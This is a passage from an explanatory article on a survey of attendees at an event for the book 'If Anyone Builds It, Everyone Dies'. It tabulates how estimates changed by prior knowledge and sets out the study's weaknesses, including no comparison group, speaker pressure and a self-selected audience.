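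|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least changed their views most, as expected if they were learning things from the arguments that others already knew. That would also help explain why the adversarial collaboration changed views so little, since its participants knew the main arguments well by the end.

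But if newcomers are catching up, their estimates should move towards those of people who already know the subject. Here, the groups started with similar estimates, and the newcomers finished with higher estimates than the more experienced attendees. Some newcomers may have given too much weight to an argument they had just heard for the first time. The groups are small, though, and the result for the self-described experts comes from two people.

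The study had no comparison group. Soares, the main speaker, also co-wrote the study, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second survey came straight after the event, and the change may have faded within days.

Researchers could test these possibilities by randomly assigning people to hear a worried speaker, a sceptical one or both, and surveying them again a month later. If newcomers moved towards whichever speaker they heard, the Harvard result would be better evidence about persuasion than about AI.
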